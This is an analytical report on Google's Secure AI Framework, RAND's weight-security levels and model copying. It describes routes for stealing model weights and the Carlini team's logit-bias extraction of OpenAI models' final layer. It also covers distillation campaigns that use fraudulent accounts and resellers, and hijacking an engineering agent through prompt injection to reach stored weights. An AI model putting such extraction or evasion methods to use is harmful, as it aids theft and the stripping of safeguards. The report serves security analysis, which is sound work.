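# Google's Secure AI Framework and Google DeepMind's position on protecting model weights

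## Model weights, attackers and security levels

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), published in June 2023, is a set of security practices for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence. Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory, first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. This is a set of protocols for severe risks from its strongest models, in which it recommends how strongly developers should protect the weights of such models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Much of the vocabulary for discussing weight theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the American research organisation RAND published in May 2024.

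### What a thief gets

A language model consists of a fixed structure, called its architecture, and a very long list of numbers that fill in that structure. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. Almost everything the trained model can do depends on these numbers, which are stored as a file. OpenAI lists the larger of its two gpt-oss models, which anyone may download, at 116.8 billion parameters (the technical name for the learned numbers) and 60.8 gibibytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, can be much larger. RAND (2024) assumed they take up terabytes of storage and expected that figure to grow.

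Training a model costs far more than copying its weights. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models now. Training also depends on data and research. A thief pays for none of this, only for running the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, a thousand dollars would buy at least 150 million words. The thief also needs to know the architecture, but RAND thought an attacker might infer that from the weights.

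The thief can also remove the safeguards. Some of these, such as input and output filters, monitoring and account bans, operate on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. The NTIA, a US government agency that studied openly released weights, noted that developers are less able to monitor use and misuse once a model runs outside their own interface. Other safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Further training can teach it to comply instead. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that access to weights allows the removal of "most safeguards". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says such access may allow the removal of any safeguard, whether trained into the model or deployed with it.

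Retraining can do more than remove refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, retrained gpt-oss to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, to learn what a hostile holder of the weights might achieve. The retrained model still fell short of OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI placed below its "High" capability level in both fields. This experiment suggests that the harm from a theft depends heavily on which model the thief takes.

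A developer also cannot recall a leaked copy. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

AI companies have other secrets, including training data, code, research know-how and chip designs, so a theft of "AI technology" may involve no weights at all. Developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so it is less exclusively theirs, and a thief who takes it still has to train a model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up on this subject, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a weights file gives its holder a working capability at once, whereas a stolen training method helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it. They think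 the method may be worth more than any single model to an attacker who has those resources, because it carries over to the next generation. A stolen chip design is even further from a working model, because somebody has to manufacture the chip and then train a model on it.

Weights are also easier for a company to guard than an architecture. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many people need to know it to do their jobs. Weights are large, and most people who use a model never need to read the raw file, so a company can keep few copies and allow access only through a restrictive interface. RAND gave this as one of its two reasons for concentrating on weights. The other was that weights combine all the costly ingredients of a model.

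### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its report, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. With their help, it sorted hostile operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. RAND's figures below show roughly the most resources an operation in each class can use.

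| Class | People | Time | Budget | RAND's examples | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
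| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups, foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 |

State operations fall into OC4 and OC5. Their advantages include money, staff and, according to RAND, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications infrastructure. The classes describe operations, so one intelligence service can appear in both. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Whether a laboratory faces a $10 million operation or a $1 billion one therefore depends on how much a government wants its model.

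RAND put insiders, meaning employees or contractors who misuse legitimate access, in the same attacker class (OC3) as criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment. As a result, SL2 doesn't cover insiders, even though RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. DeepMind's "Security Level 2+" extends RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

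Each security level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND defined each level by its goal and separately drew up a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures it estimated a system would need. It did not offer the benchmarks as a compliance standard. The goal for SL5 is worded more tentatively than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" all or most of the matching class of attack, while one at SL5 "could plausibly" claim to thwart most top-priority state operations. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

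The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be much of a hurdle to an OC5 operation. The evidence that would settle this is mostly secret, so it seems sensible to treat the upper levels as informed judgement, considerably less certain than the lower ones.

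To decide which measures belonged at which security level, RAND listed 38 routes, in nine categories, by which an attacker might get closer to the weights. Fifteen are conventional hacking, and their four categories are running unauthorised code, abusing credentials such as passwords, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the file. Five more are specific to AI, including model extraction and distillation, in which the attacker uses a model's answers to queries to copy it. The other 18 involve intercepted signals and isolated networks (three), physical entry (seven), suppliers (three) and human intelligence such as bribery or extortion (five). Strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another, since a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to an employee who takes a bribe.

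### One file, two attackers

Suppose a criminal group and a leading intelligence service both want a valuable weights file that a company keeps behind ordinary commercial security, roughly SL1. RAND's experts scored each of the 38 routes for each class of attacker on a five-point scale, where each point represents a range of probabilities that a single operation succeeds. Success means a real step towards the weights, not necessarily the whole theft. A few of the routes show how the two attackers differ.

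| Route | Criminal group (OC3) | Intelligence service, standard operation (OC4) | Intelligence service, top priority (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and using one unknown software flaw | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Drawing on a large stock of unknown flaws | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing staff | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Tapping communications | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
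| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

Ten criminals with a few months and a million dollars can send convincing emails to the company's engineers, look for a flaw in its software, or try to bribe someone. If the company finds and fixes the flaw, the criminals may have wasted most of their budget.

The intelligence service can do all of that and can keep going if any one attempt fails. It has a stock of other flaws that it has already paid for and can use against many targets. It can intercept communications while it waits. It can also send a qualified applicant to a job interview and have them work at the company for months before doing anything. If the company moves the weights to a network with no outside connection, a standard state operation does no better than the gang by that route, though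 a top-priority operation probably still gets through.

RAND's scores give the OC3 attacker a better than 80% chance of success on two of the 38 routes, a standard state operation on nine, and a top-priority state operation on 20. Nine routes, including hidden backdoors in security products, armed break-ins and the planted employee, get the lowest score for every attacker except states. (RAND gives the number as eight in its text and "about a dozen" in its summary, but the scores show nine.) The lowest score still allows up to a 20% chance, so criminals are unlikely to succeed by these routes, but they could.

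The numbers are rounded estimates based on expert opinion from 2024, and the experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about state attackers. Each OC3 score is for whichever member of that mixed class is best at the attack, so an outside gang may do worse than the table suggests on attacks that suit an insider. RAND also thought its assessments might well be too low overall, because many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. It marked the scores for deception of staff and AI-specific attacks as likely to change quickly.

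### Who speaks for Google

Several parts of Google make public statements about AI security. Privacy, Safety and Security, which Google (2025) describes as its central engineering function for user safety, builds security technology for the whole company. Its vice-president, Royal Hansen (2025), testified to the US House of Representatives about how Google secures its own AI. Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to other organisations, has its own chief information security officer. Phil Venables held that post when SAIF came out, and his teams covered risk, security, compliance and privacy, according to Google's *Phil Venables* profile page. SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023) says Hansen and Venables wrote the launch announcement. Chris Betz (2026) writes in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* as the new holder of the Cloud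 post. Google DeepMind was formed in April 2023, when DeepMind merged with the Google Brain division. John "Four" Flynn has been its head of security since May 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version of DeepMind's framework in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*.

Google states in the 2026 Frontier Safety Framework that it implements security for its models using SAIF and the company's common infrastructure. DeepMind therefore specifies the level of protection, but systems that serve all of Google provide at least some of it. RAND thanked Venables and other experts for contributing to its 2024 report, though it added that not all of them supported everything in it.

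SAIF has been described as built mainly around application security, which protects software products and their users against threats such as malicious inputs and data leaks. If that is accurate, SAIF might do little against an OC4 or OC5 operation aimed at model weights. But Google put "stealing the model" first when it listed AI-specific risks at the launch. The questions are whether the description is fair and whether SAIF, alone or together with DeepMind's later security levels, addressed the theft of frontier models by state attackers.

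## The Secure AI Framework and its entry on model theft

Google launched SAIF in June 2023 as a "conceptual framework". It consisted of six broad recommendations, which Google calls elements, and set no test for whether an organisation had met them. Google based them on its practices for ordinary software, such as reviewing code, testing it and controlling the supply chain (the outside components that go into a product). In the launch post, Google cited two of its earlier projects as precedents. SLSA, which it developed with others, is a framework for preventing tampering in the software supply chain. BeyondCorp is Google's way of managing access to its own systems and led to the "zero trust" principle that nobody should get access merely by being inside the company network.

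The post listed four risks specific to AI: "stealing the model", poisoning the training data, prompt injection (slipping malicious instructions into a model's input) and extracting confidential information from the training data. Google didn't define "stealing the model", which could mean copying the weights file or imitating the model by querying it. Its explanations of the six elements didn't mention theft, so readers had to work out which elements would help against it.

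### The six elements

The first element is "Expand strong security foundations to the AI ecosystem". An organisation should extend its existing protections to its AI systems and build the expertise to adapt them. Google's example is SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers defend against this by cleaning and limiting what users can enter, and Google suggested doing something similar for prompt injection. The analogy is limited because current language models don't rigorously separate instructions from untrusted content, as Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) acknowledged in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*. Although the example doesn't concern weights, this element bears on them more directly than any other, because access controls, encryption and network security are what protect the file from theft.

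Under "Extend detection and response to bring AI into an organization's threat universe", the organisation watches for attacks on its AI systems and prepares to respond. Google suggested monitoring the inputs and outputs of generative models for anomalies, and using threat intelligence to anticipate attacks. Such monitoring might catch someone copying a model through queries, but it would miss someone who copies the weights from storage, because that doesn't require sending the model a prompt. Detecting that kind of theft also requires monitoring the storage systems and the network, which fits this element but isn't among Google's examples.

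"Automate defenses to keep pace with existing and new threats" means using AI for defence, because attackers will probably use it to scale up their attacks. The launch post gives no concrete example, but it links to a guide for practitioners, Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach*, which describes an analyst having an AI system take apart a piece of malware and then write a YARA rule, a pattern that scanners can use to recognise the same malware elsewhere. Google added that humans should stay involved in important decisions. These measures could help defend the systems that hold weights, but no more than they would help defend any other system.

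The fourth element, "Harmonize platform level controls to ensure consistent security across the organization", means giving every AI application the same protections. Google gave the example of building protections into two of its own products, Vertex AI, its cloud platform for developing and running models, and Security AI Workbench, a platform for security tools. It also mentioned its Perspective API, which scores comments for abusive language, as a capability a whole organisation can share. Google didn't connect consistency to model weights, but it matters a great deal for protecting them. If a company guards its production servers well but a research team keeps the same weights on a loosely managed machine, a thief will target that machine.

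"Adapt controls to adjust mitigations and create faster feedback loops for AI deployment" covers continual testing and adjustment. Google's examples include learning from incidents and user feedback, updating training data, fine-tuning models to respond better to attacks, and running red-team exercises, in which friendly hackers simulate attacks. In the guide, Google told practitioners to keep up with prompt injection, data poisoning and evasion (altering an input so that the model misjudges it). Most of these measures change how the model behaves, so they are little use once someone else has the weights and can retrain the model. Red-teaming is the exception, since an organisation can ask its red team to try to steal the weights.

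The last element is "Contextualize AI system risks in surrounding business processes". The organisation assesses the risks of each use of AI from end to end, including where the data came from and how the system behaves in operation, and automates checks of its performance. In the guide, Google recommended an inventory of all models with a risk profile for each. An inventory helps to protect weights because an organisation can't guard a copy it has lost track of. Google's suggested way of ranking the risks is less helpful. It wrote that systems used in healthcare or finance will probably need heavier security than those used in marketing or customer service. By that ranking, a frontier model that answers customers' questions would rank low, even though its weights would be worth just as much to a thief as they would if it diagnosed patients.

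### The intended reader

Google addressed the practitioners' guide to organisations that were adopting AI, many of them for the first time. Google said SAIF addresses the concerns of "security and risk professionals". The guide has four steps, in which an organisation works out what it wants AI for, assembles a team that includes lawyers, auditors and business managers, gives the team a primer on terms such as "large language model", and applies the six elements. A frontier laboratory doesn't need the primer. The guide also covers training a model in-house, but mostly as an alternative to buying one.

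Google later described the audience more broadly. *Why SAIF?* says the framework is for "any organization involved in creating AI models, products, or features", which includes frontier developers. The page also describes SAIF as a public version of the internal framework Google uses to secure its own AI. Its list of risks begins with "model exfiltration" instead of "stealing the model", which removes some of the ambiguity in the 2023 wording.

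The guide contains very little about theft. In the clearest passage, Google wrote that encryption may be needed to protect models and their data "from being stolen or tampered with", and that an organisation can restrict the encryption keys to certain roles. Google also listed "model protection" among newer security technologies without explaining it, and recommended periodic reviews of the measures that protect "AI models and applications". It recommended tracking supply chain assets, code and training data, and monitoring them for unauthorised access, but didn't name weights among these assets.

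Google's guide refers to attackers only as "malicious actors" and does not distinguish amateurs from intelligence services. In a companion report the following month, *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, Fabian and Crisp (2023) wrote that Google's red team imitates nation states, well-known hacking groups, activists, lone criminals and malicious insiders. They listed "exfiltration" as one of six kinds of attack they considered most relevant and realistic for AI systems, but they expected most real attacks on these systems to be "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats.

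Google was already simulating state attacks on itself when it launched SAIF, but it didn't ask readers of the guide to prepare for them. That was probably sensible for a company installing its first chatbot, because such a company has much more to fear from ordinary criminals, but a frontier developer that relied on the guide alone would be poorly advised.

### The Risk Map

SAIF became much more specific in October 2024, when *SAIF Risk Assessment* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) announced a website with a questionnaire and an interactive Risk Map. The map shows how an AI system is built and used, and marks where 15 risks arise, where they become visible and where an organisation can reduce them.

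It has four components:

- Data covers the original sources, the filtering and processing, and the final training set.
- Infrastructure covers the code, the training process, the storage of data and models, and the "serving" systems that run a finished model for its users.
- Model covers the model itself and the filters on its inputs and outputs.
- Application covers the product that people use and any agents (AI systems that can take actions) connected to it.

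Google's *SAIF Map* also divides organisations into model creators, who train or fine-tune models, and model consumers, who build products with them. A company that sends queries to someone else's model is a consumer. Google DeepMind and a retailer that fine-tunes a small open model are both creators, and the map has the same advice for both. A consumer that stores a model itself still has weights to protect.

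According to Google's *SAIF risk map components*, attacks on model weights can do as much damage as attacks on the code of traditional software. Google warned that attackers could try to "poison, manipulate, or steal" data, models or weights in storage. Its first step is traditional security for the places where models are trained, stored and served, including physical access, the machines and the network.

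The page also describes where copies of the model are stored. During training, the system repeatedly saves the model's current state, called a checkpoint, to local storage, where it stays until a newer one overwrites it. After training, the developer uploads the finished model to a central repository, and the serving systems then need it too. A thief could therefore steal the model from several places, in some cases well before its release.

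### The Model Exfiltration entry

Google's *Risks* describes each of the 15 risks. It defines Model Exfiltration as "unauthorized appropriation of an AI model", whether to replicate what the model does or to extract intellectual property.

Google describes several ways a model can be stolen. Someone could hack into a cloud environment and take a generative model, and Google notes that the file is small enough that its size is not a major obstacle. Models and weights are also at risk inside the organisation, at every stage from development to production. Insiders could steal them, as could outsiders who have taken over a highly privileged insider's account. If a model runs on a phone or another device, anyone who has the hardware may be able to access it. The tour in Google's *SAIF Risk Map* attributes the risk to storage or serving systems that lack adequate security, and recommends hardening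 both.

The entry covers impact only briefly. Google compares stealing a model to stealing code and says that it has implications for intellectual property, security and privacy. It doesn't discuss how a thief might use the model to harm other people, such as by removing the safeguards and using it for cyberattacks. The entry seems to be mainly about harm to the owner. This matters because a company that thinks of its weights as valuable property will protect them in proportion to their value to the company, which could be far less than the damage a thief could do with them.

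The entry's real example is the leak of Meta's Llama model, which appeared online without the licence review that Meta required. This is an odd example of hacking, because Meta was already giving the weights to approved applicants. The leak shows how hard it is to contain a file after sharing it, but not much about break-ins to a developer's systems.

Google assigns the risk to both creators and consumers and lists three controls against it. Google's *Controls* explains them:

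- Model and Data Inventory Management means tracking all the data, code, models and tools that go into AI applications.
- Model and Data Access Controls means minimising internal access to models, weights and datasets, both in storage and in use.
- Secure-by-Default ML Tooling means using software and hardware whose standard settings are already safe (ML is machine learning).

Google's *Risk Self Assessment* questionnaire adds a fourth control, Model and Data Integrity Management. That control is for detecting changes to a model, and copying a file doesn't change it, so the list of three makes more sense. One of the 13 questions is whether the organisation has robust access controls to prevent "unauthorized reading or copying" of its models. The question doesn't define "robust" or specify whom the controls should be able to stop.

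These descriptions are short, but Google Cloud has published a more practical version. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) matches each control to products that business customers can use. Suppose a customer stores its own model's weights in Google Cloud, and an attacker takes over an engineer's account.

Google encrypts everything in storage by default, which mainly protects against someone who gets hold of the physical disks. An attacker with an engineer's access can still read any file the engineer can. The customer can limit this by giving each account only the permissions it needs. If the engineer needs access to the model, the customer can add a virtual perimeter called VPC Service Controls, which blocks transfers to services outside it. Curry and Beanish recommend the perimeter specifically against malicious insiders and compromised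 machines that try to exfiltrate a model. For very sensitive work, Confidential Computing keeps the model encrypted in memory while it runs, so the cloud's administrators can't read it.

The customer has to set up all of these except the basic encryption. It also has to turn on some of the logs that would help to reconstruct a theft, because Google Cloud logs administrative changes by default but makes logs of who accessed data optional. A customer could therefore follow SAIF in outline, leave these settings at their defaults, and have trouble finding out who had read its weights.

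### Theft and tampering

Two other entries on the map cover attacks on the same systems. Both involve an attacker changing something, whereas a thief can copy a model without changing it.

Model Source Tampering means altering a model's code, its weights or the outside software it depends on, through the supply chain or with an insider's help. This may introduce a vulnerability or a hidden behaviour. Some backdoors are in the definition of the model's architecture and can survive complete retraining. Google's example is an attack on PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, that put a malicious component into one of its nightly releases. Google lists the same three controls as for theft, plus integrity management, which is useful here because there is a change to detect.

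Model Deployment Tampering happens later, when an organisation puts the model into service. An attacker might alter the deployment process so that the model behaves differently, or break into the serving systems. Google mentions critical flaws in TorchServe, a tool for serving PyTorch models, that let outsiders run their own code. Google's main example comes from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where a malicious model could tamper with others because they ran on shared infrastructure. The only control Google names for this risk is secure-by-default tooling.

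The distinction between tampering and theft is useful for choosing defences but less useful for predicting what an attacker will do. Someone who can run code on a serving machine may well be able to copy the weights loaded on it, so one break-in could lead to both. A developer can detect tampering by comparing a suspect file with a trusted copy, but this check doesn't reveal theft because copying a model leaves the original unchanged.

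The map has a separate entry, Model Reverse Engineering, for copying a model through its answers to queries.

### The extension to AI agents

In October 2025, Google expanded the framework to cover agents and called the result SAIF 2.0. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a second risk map, this one for agents, and the donation of the original map's data to the Coalition for Secure AI. Flynn had also announced the third version of DeepMind's framework weeks earlier.

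The ideas came largely from the white paper by Díaz and colleagues, who focused on two risks. One is rogue actions, where an agent does something harmful or unintended because an attacker has manipulated it or because it has misunderstood its user, such as emailing the wrong Mike. The other is sensitive data disclosure, where an agent reveals private information. They proposed three principles: an agent should have clearly defined human controllers, its powers should be limited, and people should be able to observe what it does and plans to do.

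Google's *Focus on Agents* turns these principles into three controls. Users approve actions that change their data or that the agent takes on their behalf, the agent gets only the permissions it needs, and logs record its actions and reasoning. Google marks the third control, Agent Observability, as new.

None of this changed SAIF's treatment of weights. On the agents page, Google uses "exfiltration" to mean the leaking of users' emails, files or source code. In their announcement, Kotsovinos and Flynn mention state-backed attackers as people who use AI to attack others, but not as possible thieves of a model.

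Google could have connected AI agents to model theft. AI companies increasingly use agents for their own engineering. If an agent can reach the systems where weights are stored, an attacker who hijacked it through prompt injection would have close to an insider's access and might be able to steal the weights. Strict permissions would help, but Google maps that control to other risks and not to Model Exfiltration.

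### Counting the risks and controls

The Risk Map offers a way to test the description of SAIF as "mainly around application security". The table below sorts the 15 risks by where they mainly arise or show up in Google's tour of the map. Some span more than one component, so a few could reasonably go elsewhere. The last column gives the number of controls Google lists under each component.

| Component | Risks | Number of risks | Number of controls |
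|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Denial of ML Service, Model Reverse Engineering, Insecure Integrated Component, Rogue Actions | 4 | 5 |
| Model | Prompt Injection, Model Evasion, Sensitive Data Disclosure, Inferred Sensitive Data, Insecure Model Output | 5 | 3 |
| Data | Data Poisoning, Unauthorized Training Data, Excessive Data Handling | 3 | 4 |
| Infrastructure | Model Source Tampering, Model Exfiltration, Model Deployment Tampering | 3 | 4 |

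Another eight controls, such as red-teaming, threat detection and staff policies, apply across all the risks, which brings the total to 24.

The description is wrong if "application" means only the component of that name, which accounts for four of the 15 risks and five of the 24 controls. But application security also covers malicious inputs and data leaks, and the five risks in the model row are of this kind. Counting both rows gives nine of the 15 risks, and eight of the 16 controls that belong to a particular component, so "mainly" is about right for the risks but slightly overstates the share of controls.

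Stored weights are the direct target in two of the framework's 15 risks, Model Exfiltration and Model Source Tampering, but only Model Exfiltration is about stealing them. Three of the 24 controls are mapped to Model Exfiltration by name, all in the infrastructure category. Access control is the only control whose description mentions weights.

These numbers measure breadth, and a single well-run access control system might do more for security than several prompt filters. They also depend on what counts as an application. In *SAIF in the real world*, a Google Cloud paper on applying the framework, Chuvakin and Stone use the word for both the finished product and the whole process of writing and deploying an AI system's code. Almost anything could be application security under that definition, yet they put their advice to limit access to "raw models representations and weights" under infrastructure.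 They also suggest that organisations ask how they will protect a model from theft during development.

The description fits the 2023 launch better than it fits the later map. At the launch, Google's most concrete example of an attack was prompt injection, and the company suggested monitoring a model's inputs and outputs. By late 2024, weight theft had its own entry, with named controls and an explicit warning about insiders. SAIF can fairly be described as mostly about AI products and their users, but Google did include weight theft in it.

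## Copying a model through its public interface

A company that sells access to a model has to let strangers send it prompts and keep the answers. With enough answers, a customer can copy some of what the model does without breaking into anything. People often call this model theft, the same term they use for stealing the weights file, but the two give the copier different things and require different defences.

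### Exfiltration, extraction and distillation

In exfiltration, a thief copies the weights from the developer's systems and then has the model itself. Developers can guard against this with the same measures that protect any valuable file, such as access controls, encryption, network monitoring and careful hiring.

In model extraction, an attacker works out a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers, without breaking into the developer's systems. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, distinguish two aims. One is "fidelity", a copy that responds like the original to every input, which the attacker pursues by trying to calculate the original's parameters. The other is "accuracy", which requires only that the copy perform as well as the original on some kind of task. Calculating the parameters requires detailed numerical output from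 the model, much of which a developer can withhold.

Distillation is a common way to pursue accuracy. The attacker collects a strong model's answers and trains another model, the student, to imitate them. The student has its own weights and may be much smaller than the original. The attacker still has to pay to train it, and it may do badly on subjects the attacker's questions didn't cover. Developers also distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and Google Cloud offers tools for this. An unauthorised distiller can look much like a legitimate customer, so the developer has to watch for unusual accounts and patterns of use, limit queries, and reveal less in each answer.

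Google tends to use "model extraction" and "distillation attack" for the same activity. Keeping the terms separate is useful because a developer can change a few technical settings to stop attackers from calculating a model's parameters, whereas distillation requires only the ordinary answers that customers pay for.

### The Model Reverse Engineering entry

SAIF's Risk Map calls copying a model through its interface Model Reverse Engineering and lists it separately from Model Exfiltration. Google defines it as "cloning or recreating a model by analyzing a model's inputs, outputs, and behaviors". The copier might want to build an imitation product or develop attacks on the original. Google describes an attacker who repeatedly queries an interface that has no rate limits, gathers thousands of questions and answers, and trains a copy for less than the original cost. Its example is Alpaca 7B,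 which a Stanford team made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 instruction-following examples that the team had generated with an OpenAI model.

Google maps one control to this risk, application access management, which covers who can use an application and how. This is also the only control it maps to Denial of ML Service, in which someone floods a model with computationally intensive queries. Google makes model consumers solely responsible for the control.

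It is a bit odd that the entry makes model consumers responsible for this risk. A shop with a chatbot can limit how many questions each visitor asks, but it sees only its own visitors, while the company that runs the model sees the traffic from all its customers. Google counts as a consumer when it builds products on Gemini, so the entry doesn't exempt it. But some of the useful defences involve changing the model or what it reveals, which is the creator's job. Threat detection, one of the map's general controls, also applies here.

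The entry is also relevant to the description of SAIF as "mainly around application security". Application security is the right tool against distillation, because a paying customer can save the model's answers however well the developer protects the weights file.

### The layer that researchers recovered in 2024

Carlini and colleagues were the first to recover precise internal numbers from a production language model by querying it. Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI.

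They targeted the model's last layer. Just before it produces a token, a language model has reduced everything it has computed to a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is called the model's width. It multiplies this list by a large table of weights, **W**, to get a score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities (the "softmax" step). For a prompt *p*, with *g*(*p*) standing for the list of *h* numbers, the output is

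softmax(**W** · *g*(*p*)).

The vocabulary size *l* is much larger than the width *h*. In the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is 8,192, so each response contains 32,000 scores that can vary in only 8,192 independent ways. Similarly, if many objects in a room all lie on one flat sheet, each position has three coordinates, but two numbers are enough to describe it.

Once an attacker has collected the full scores for enough random prompts, each new set is a combination of earlier ones. The number of sets needed to reach this point is the model's width. When the researchers tested this on Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of independent sets stopped growing at 2,048. Standard linear algebra on the same scores then gives the last layer, but only in the form **W** · **G**, where **G** is an unknown *h* × *h* table that scrambles the result.

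Commercial interfaces didn't show customers all the scores, but some let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens (a setting called logit bias) and see the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. The researchers could reconstruct the remaining scores by combining the two. They tried this on five OpenAI models, the only production models for which they could get permission in advance.

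| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers extracted the whole layer only from ada and babbage. To keep the other three models' weights secure, they only estimated the cost of extracting them. They deleted the data afterwards. Google's PaLM-2 interface had the same weakness.

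OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The paper discusses several defenses, including removing logit bias, forbidding customers to combine it with probabilities (which makes the attack about ten times as expensive), and adding noise to the scores. All make the product slightly worse for honest customers, some of whom use logit bias to control what a model writes.

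The attack yielded only a small fraction of the model's weights. In the large LLaMA model, a layer of this kind has about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total. The earlier layers contain non-linear steps that the attack's linear algebra can't undo, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer. Other researchers had recovered complete networks from queries, but those networks were tiny and simple. Their methods relied on making very small changes to the input, which isn't possible with a model that accepts only whole tokens. The methods also couldn't handle components such as attention (the mechanism by which a language model relates the words of a text to one another).

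Carlini and colleagues wrote that learning the last layer seemed to have no immediate practical consequences, and that they didn't expect to steal an entire production model this way. Eight months later, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) surveyed earlier work and still listed only the theft of isolated components of large models, such as prompts, decoding settings and this last layer. An outsider could spend a few dollars to learn a fact that OpenAI kept secret, but couldn't get a working model.

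The researchers left open whether attacks like theirs were more dangerous than distillation. In 2026, the complaints from AI companies were about distillation.

### Distillation attempts against Gemini

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and spies, reported in February 2026 that distillation attempts had increased over the previous year. The group suspected private companies and researchers around the world but named none of them (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026). It had seen no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 from the state hacking groups it tracks. In its summary, Google (2026) called such distillation "a type of corporate espionage" and expected other businesses with AI models to face it soon.

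The group described in detail one campaign in which attackers used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's reasoning traces, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. These traces are valuable for training a student model because they show the steps as well as the answer. Google normally gives users only a summary, so the attackers tried to make Gemini reveal the full text. The range of questions suggested that they wanted to reproduce its reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the traces. It did not say how many useful answers the attackers had already collected.

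Google also disabled accounts and used defences that can make a student model trained on the answers perform worse. It warned that distillers may face legal action for breaking its terms of service. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) pointed out that this is Google's own account of its defences, and called the company's description of the activity as intellectual property theft "somewhat loaded".

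A campaign of 100,000 prompts is small compared with what other companies have reported. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, which many ordinary customers would exceed. The limit on each account that the Risk Map entry suggests would do little against a campaign spread across so many accounts.

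In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies listed versions of Gemini among the models that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had distilled. They said the companies get around regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations", switch routes automatically when a developer blocks one, and check the quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures. They recommended that developers monitor usage, share intelligence, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers.

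Some of the advisory's details should be treated with caution. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models DeepSeek used includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. That description is accurate, but it doesn't answer the accusation about fraudulent accounts.

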